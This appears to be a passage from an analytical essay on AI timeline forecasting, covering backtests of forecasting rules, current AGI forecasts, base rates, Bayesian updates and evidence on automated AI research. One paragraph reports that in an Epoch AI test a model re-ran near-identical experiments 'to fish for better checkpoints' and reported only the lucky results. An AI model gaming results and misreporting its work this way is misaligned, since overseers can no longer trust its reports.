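The classification is also flexible. The genome project needed no safety approval, but it did need much better sequencing machines, so a strict judge could give it 20%. The same judge might call a self-driving car a new kind of machine even with a person at the wheel. Those two changes raise the rule's score from 0.04 to 0.21. The score for cheap trials can also range from 0.04 to 0.21, depending on how one classifies the same two cases. The other five cases don't distinguish between the two rules.

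Averaging all six rules avoids having to choose one, and the average scores 0.19. Without the two hunches, the average of the other four scores 0.28. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the hunches, which are the easiest rules to fit in hindsight.

### Three cases left out

A fairer test is to apply the winning rule to cases that played no part in choosing it.

| Starting date and question | Deadline | Outcome | Promised technology | Measured trend | Building and approval |
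|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976: Will supersonic airliners carry a tenth of transatlantic passengers? | 1996 | No | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 1990: Will US regulators approve a gene therapy? | 2010 | No, first approved in 2017 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2010: Will a company land an orbital rocket's first stage upright and fly it again? | 2020 | Yes, SpaceX in 2017 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| **Mean Brier score** | | | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

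The winning rule's score worsens from 0.04 to 0.24, barely better than answering 50%, and the plain 40% does slightly better. The trend rule does worst because of supersonic flight. Airliners became much faster from the 1930s to the 1960s, and Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, was more than twice as fast as an ordinary jet. But it was noisy and expensive to run, airlines bought very few, and it last flew in 2003.

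Few people in 2010 would have described rocket launches as cheap trials, but it is easy to classify the rocket that way in hindsight. SpaceX practised landings with boosters that had just launched paying customers' cargo, so each attempt cost relatively little extra, and it was easy to see whether a landing had succeeded. Reclassifying the rocket would raise the cheap-trials rule's forecast from 20% to 80% and give the rule its best possible score, 0.04, on all three cases. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of reclassification, which can happen without any intention to cheat.

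These three cases also can't test the building rule's 80% forecast for technologies that need neither new machines nor a regulator's permission. All three needed at least one, so the rule gave each 20% and scored the same as "no change."

The 2016 survey of AI researchers is a reason to doubt both hunches. Three of the tasks that computers still couldn't do by early 2023 involved video games, where trials are easy to run and the score is recorded automatically. Either hunch would have led to a forecast of 80% for those tasks.

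Kott and Perconti's comparison of forecasts about information technology and physical systems is the closest thing to a proper count. Their graders found 36 of 38 information forecasts at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 physical ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts about sensing did best, with an average grade of 0.95, and those about direct-fire weapons did worst, at 0.50.

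So forecasts that require building things do seem less likely to come true, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 80% and 20%. If the building rule used Kott and Perconti's average grades of 87% and 65% as its probabilities, it would score 0.19 on the original seven cases and 0.32 on the three left out. Part of the problem is that their rates are for capability claims, while the questions about supersonic flight and gene therapy required wide use or a regulator's approval. A forecaster would need to lower these rates for deployment claims, but nobody has yet counted enough cases to know by how much.

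## What the record implies for AI timelines

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different events. The disagreement is easier to follow as three claims with the same deadline:

- Capability: by the end of 2036, AI does at least as well as a strong professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in nearly every occupation, under test conditions.
- Deployment: by the end of 2036, AI does more than half of the non-physical work, measured in hours, that Americans did for pay in 2026.
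- Robots: by the end of 2036, machines do most physical jobs as well as a trained worker, under test conditions.

| Claim | Closest past cases | Main obstacle | Building-and-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Protein structure prediction, olympiad mathematics | Finding a method that works | 80% |
| Deployment | Driverless taxis, genomic medicine | Permission, training and reorganisation | 20% |
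| Robots | Fusion reactors, assemblers | New machines | 20% |

The rule did little better than a constant forecast of 50% on the cases left out of the backtest, so these figures are only starting points. The 20% for deployment is also debatable, because much office work doesn't require regulatory approval.

### Current forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI. The AI Futures Project later published two updates, one on automated programming (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and one on automated office work (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis have also given dates, reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI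 Within Three Years*.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | A commercial system that can beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
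| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
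| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so their even-odds date is closer to 2057. The question also requires most panelists to agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after the system appears.

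The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Like the 1976 fusion plan, these forecasts are conditional, so an overall forecast has to allow for the chance that the condition fails. The August ranges are also wide. Lifland's 10–90% range for automated coding runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland and colleagues' simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is u now, and a company could do without programmers at U, then:

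months left = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was a factor of 2, that it had to reach 20, and that the amount above 1 would double every 5 months. Those estimates give 21 months, or May 2028. But he thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August it moved again, to November 2027. Part of the April change came because he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder must handle, from three years to one. He estimates that the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, so this change alone brings the date about six months closer.

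Hassabis has also shortened his AGI forecast, from "three to five years" to "two to three years", according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 must derive general relativity. Nearly every working professional would fail it, so AI could do most cognitive work long before passing the test.

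### Stretching the dates

Readers can use a scenario's measured pace to correct its remaining dates. If the scenario puts an event m months after its start, the event should come m/p months after that start, where p is the pace.

*AI 2027* put fully automated coding and superintelligence about 21 and 33 months after its publication in April 2025.

| Measured pace | When measured | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
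|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | July 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | August 2026, top of the range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The corrected date for superintelligence moved by more than a year in six months, so stretching gives a much less stable answer than the formula suggests. The answer also depends on what one measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had forecast for five months later. Kokotajlo and colleagues also used their most likely year for AGI, so stretching it doesn't produce a median.

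Todd's ratio for company leaders puts the actual wait at one to three times the promised wait. Applying this to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range of October 2028 to October 2035. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date was 18 months away at publication, so the same ratio gives March 2028 to March 2031.

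Todd's ratio comes from promises about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer periods. Sergey Brin promised self-driving cars in five years, and they took eight if the driver's seat has to be empty, a ratio of 1.6. Dean promised ignition at NIF in six years, and it took 18, a ratio of 3. Both promises eventually came true, and including the failures would raise the upper end of the range. Legg's timeline shouldn't be stretched by any of these ratios, because his 65% probability already allows for delay.

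### A base rate for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew only how long researchers had tried to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If the first year had a 1/N chance of success and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next k years is:

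k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, meaning a first-year chance of 1/2. After 64 failed years by 2020, it gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected that rule and looked at classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He preferred a first-year chance of 1/300, which gives 16/379, or 4%, over the same period.

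With N at 300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the next 16 years only from 5% to 4%. So the founders' missed dates are weak evidence that AGI is still far off, though they do show that the founders were overconfident.

Davidson also tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years. Both were growing fast, so many more attempts at AGI would fit into the next decade. His weighted average, which included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Six of the 16 years to 2036 have since passed without AGI. If the 8% was spread evenly over the 16 years, about 5% is left for the remaining ten.

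### Counting the same surprise six times

This 5% ignores everything AI has learned to do, so the next step is to update it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19.

Forecasters underestimated AI performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the olympiad, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. If each miss was four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, and the six misses are treated as independent, together they multiply the odds of AGI by 2036 by 4⁶, or 4,096. That would raise a starting probability of about 5% to 99.5%.

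That is far too confident, because the forecasters overlapped and, as in the 2022 tournament, the misses largely had the same cause. If the misses have a correlation of ρ with each other, n of them carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between misses (ρ) is 0.8, six misses count as 1.2 independent ones. They multiply the odds by 4^1.2, or about 5.3, which raises the probability from 5% to 22%. If ρ is 0.5, the probability rises to 36%. All these inputs are guesses, but the correlation affects the result more than adding a seventh benchmark would.

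Some of the misses are also weak evidence individually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems.

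### Can AI do AI research?

Direct tests of research ability are more informative, because an AI that can improve AI could shorten all the later steps. The results of these tests are mixed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, doubles about every 110 days and has reached 27 hours for public models. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). At the current rate, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 22 months, around autumn 2028. If the doubling time returned to its earlier average of 210 days, that would happen in mid-2030.

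METR's exact time horizons are uncertain, but this barely affects the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about four months. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time itself.

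The larger problem is that these tasks have checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to develop a new training technique. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical runs, in its own words, "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and then reported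 the lucky results. Newer models that probably knew the paper on the human technique still fell short of the human result.

A Princeton test had a similar result. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*'s publisher, reports that researchers gave an AI system the questions behind two conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. The people who wrote the papers rated its attempts 2 and 1 out of 6.

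Both tests are small and compare AI with human projects that succeeded, though many human projects fail. Neither gave a second human team the same question and budget. But AI also failed at carrying out ideas and reporting them honestly, which a competent researcher should manage even when an idea doesn't work.

AI can still speed up research without inventing much. If it makes a share f of the work s times faster, and the steps have to happen one after another, the overall speed-up is:

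1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes half the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 1.8 times as fast. If it never helps with the other half, the whole job can't get done more than twice as fast.

This is close to what METR found at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

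The finding surprised even enthusiasts. A speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive model-based forecast from August. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research keeps accelerating by itself. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

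Suppose that, given the benchmark misses, this speed-up is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The probability of AGI by 2036 then rises from 22% to 74%. A ratio of 5 gives 58%, and a ratio of 20 gives 85%. The base rate still matters, because starting from 1% instead of 5%, the same evidence with a ratio of 10 gives only 35%.

### The case that skeptics are right this time

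The strongest recent evidence for skeptics comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a METR-based estimate of a 26.7-hour time horizon at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

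AI agents' performance on real work is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" on time. These results make that success look less impressive, because OpenAI's definition included tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

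If both measures grow at the same rate, a 133-fold gap in task length is a lag of only about seven doublings, or 25 months at METR's pace. The slower growth is a more serious objection, but it is based on a few months of data from one company. Impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, could also lower the figure. If 15% of tasks can't be done as written, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

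Skeptics can also point to fusion, where rapid progress stopped when the next machine became too expensive. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, made a similar argument about AI. It put growth at ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still growth of ten times a year.

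AI companies, however, are still building their next machines. LEAP's experts expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is only about 17% a year, so most of any tenfold yearly growth in ability would have to come from better chips, better methods and a larger share of capacity for AI. Enthusiasts reply that AI, unlike a tokamak, can help design its successor, and that it already helps to find better methods.

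Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't show that AI is approaching human-level work at a steady rate.

The skeptics' safest argument is that deployment will be slow. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models earned 65% of the available marks, but an employer may still need someone to find and fix what they got wrong. Cost could also slow deployment. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. LEAP's limit is five times the human cost, so agents at that price would have to replace at least $4,600 of human work a day, although one person's agents may do the work of several people.

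By Todd's figures, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and he forecast 12% by 2027. If the share reaches 12% at the end of 2027 and the ratio of assisted to unassisted tasks keeps growing at the same rate, AI will assist with half of all work tasks around late 2032, though it would take longer for AI to do the work without a person.

### A range for each claim

| Claim, by the end of 2036 | Range | What would raise it | What would lower it |
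|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 55–85% | AI matches new human research that it hasn't seen | METR's doubling time returns to seven months or more |
| Deployment | 10–35% | Employers hand over whole jobs, including the checking | AI keeps needing a person to review most of its work |
| Robots | 15–45% | One robot learns many physical jobs without custom engineering | Each new job takes years of separate development, as driving did |

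The capability range comes from the worked update, which uses likelihood ratios of 5 to 20 for the research evidence. It is far above the LEAP experts' implied 20% by 2039. Their recent capability forecasts were too low, which is a reason to go higher than 20%, but in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run views. Giving little weight to the redacted evidence from Anthropic would lead to an estimate below the range.

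For deployment, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is capable enough by the end of 2030 and, if so, a 20–60% chance that it takes over half the work within six years. Multiplying these gives 10–30%, and the range allows a little more in case AI becomes capable later but spreads quickly. Driverless cars took ten years to go from Google's announcement to a public service with no driver, but software may spread faster because it needs no new vehicle.

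The robot range is the least certain. The building rule gives 20%, while Kott and Perconti's forecasts of physical military systems earned an average grade of 65%. Those forecasts were mostly about single systems, so a claim about most physical jobs should get a number below 65%.

All three ranges assume that governments and companies don't stop frontier development for several years. If they do, the forecasts should be void, like the fusion dates that depended on money Congress never provided.

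Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test. If a model matches a human technique it hasn't seen, that should raise the capability estimate much more than another benchmark record would.
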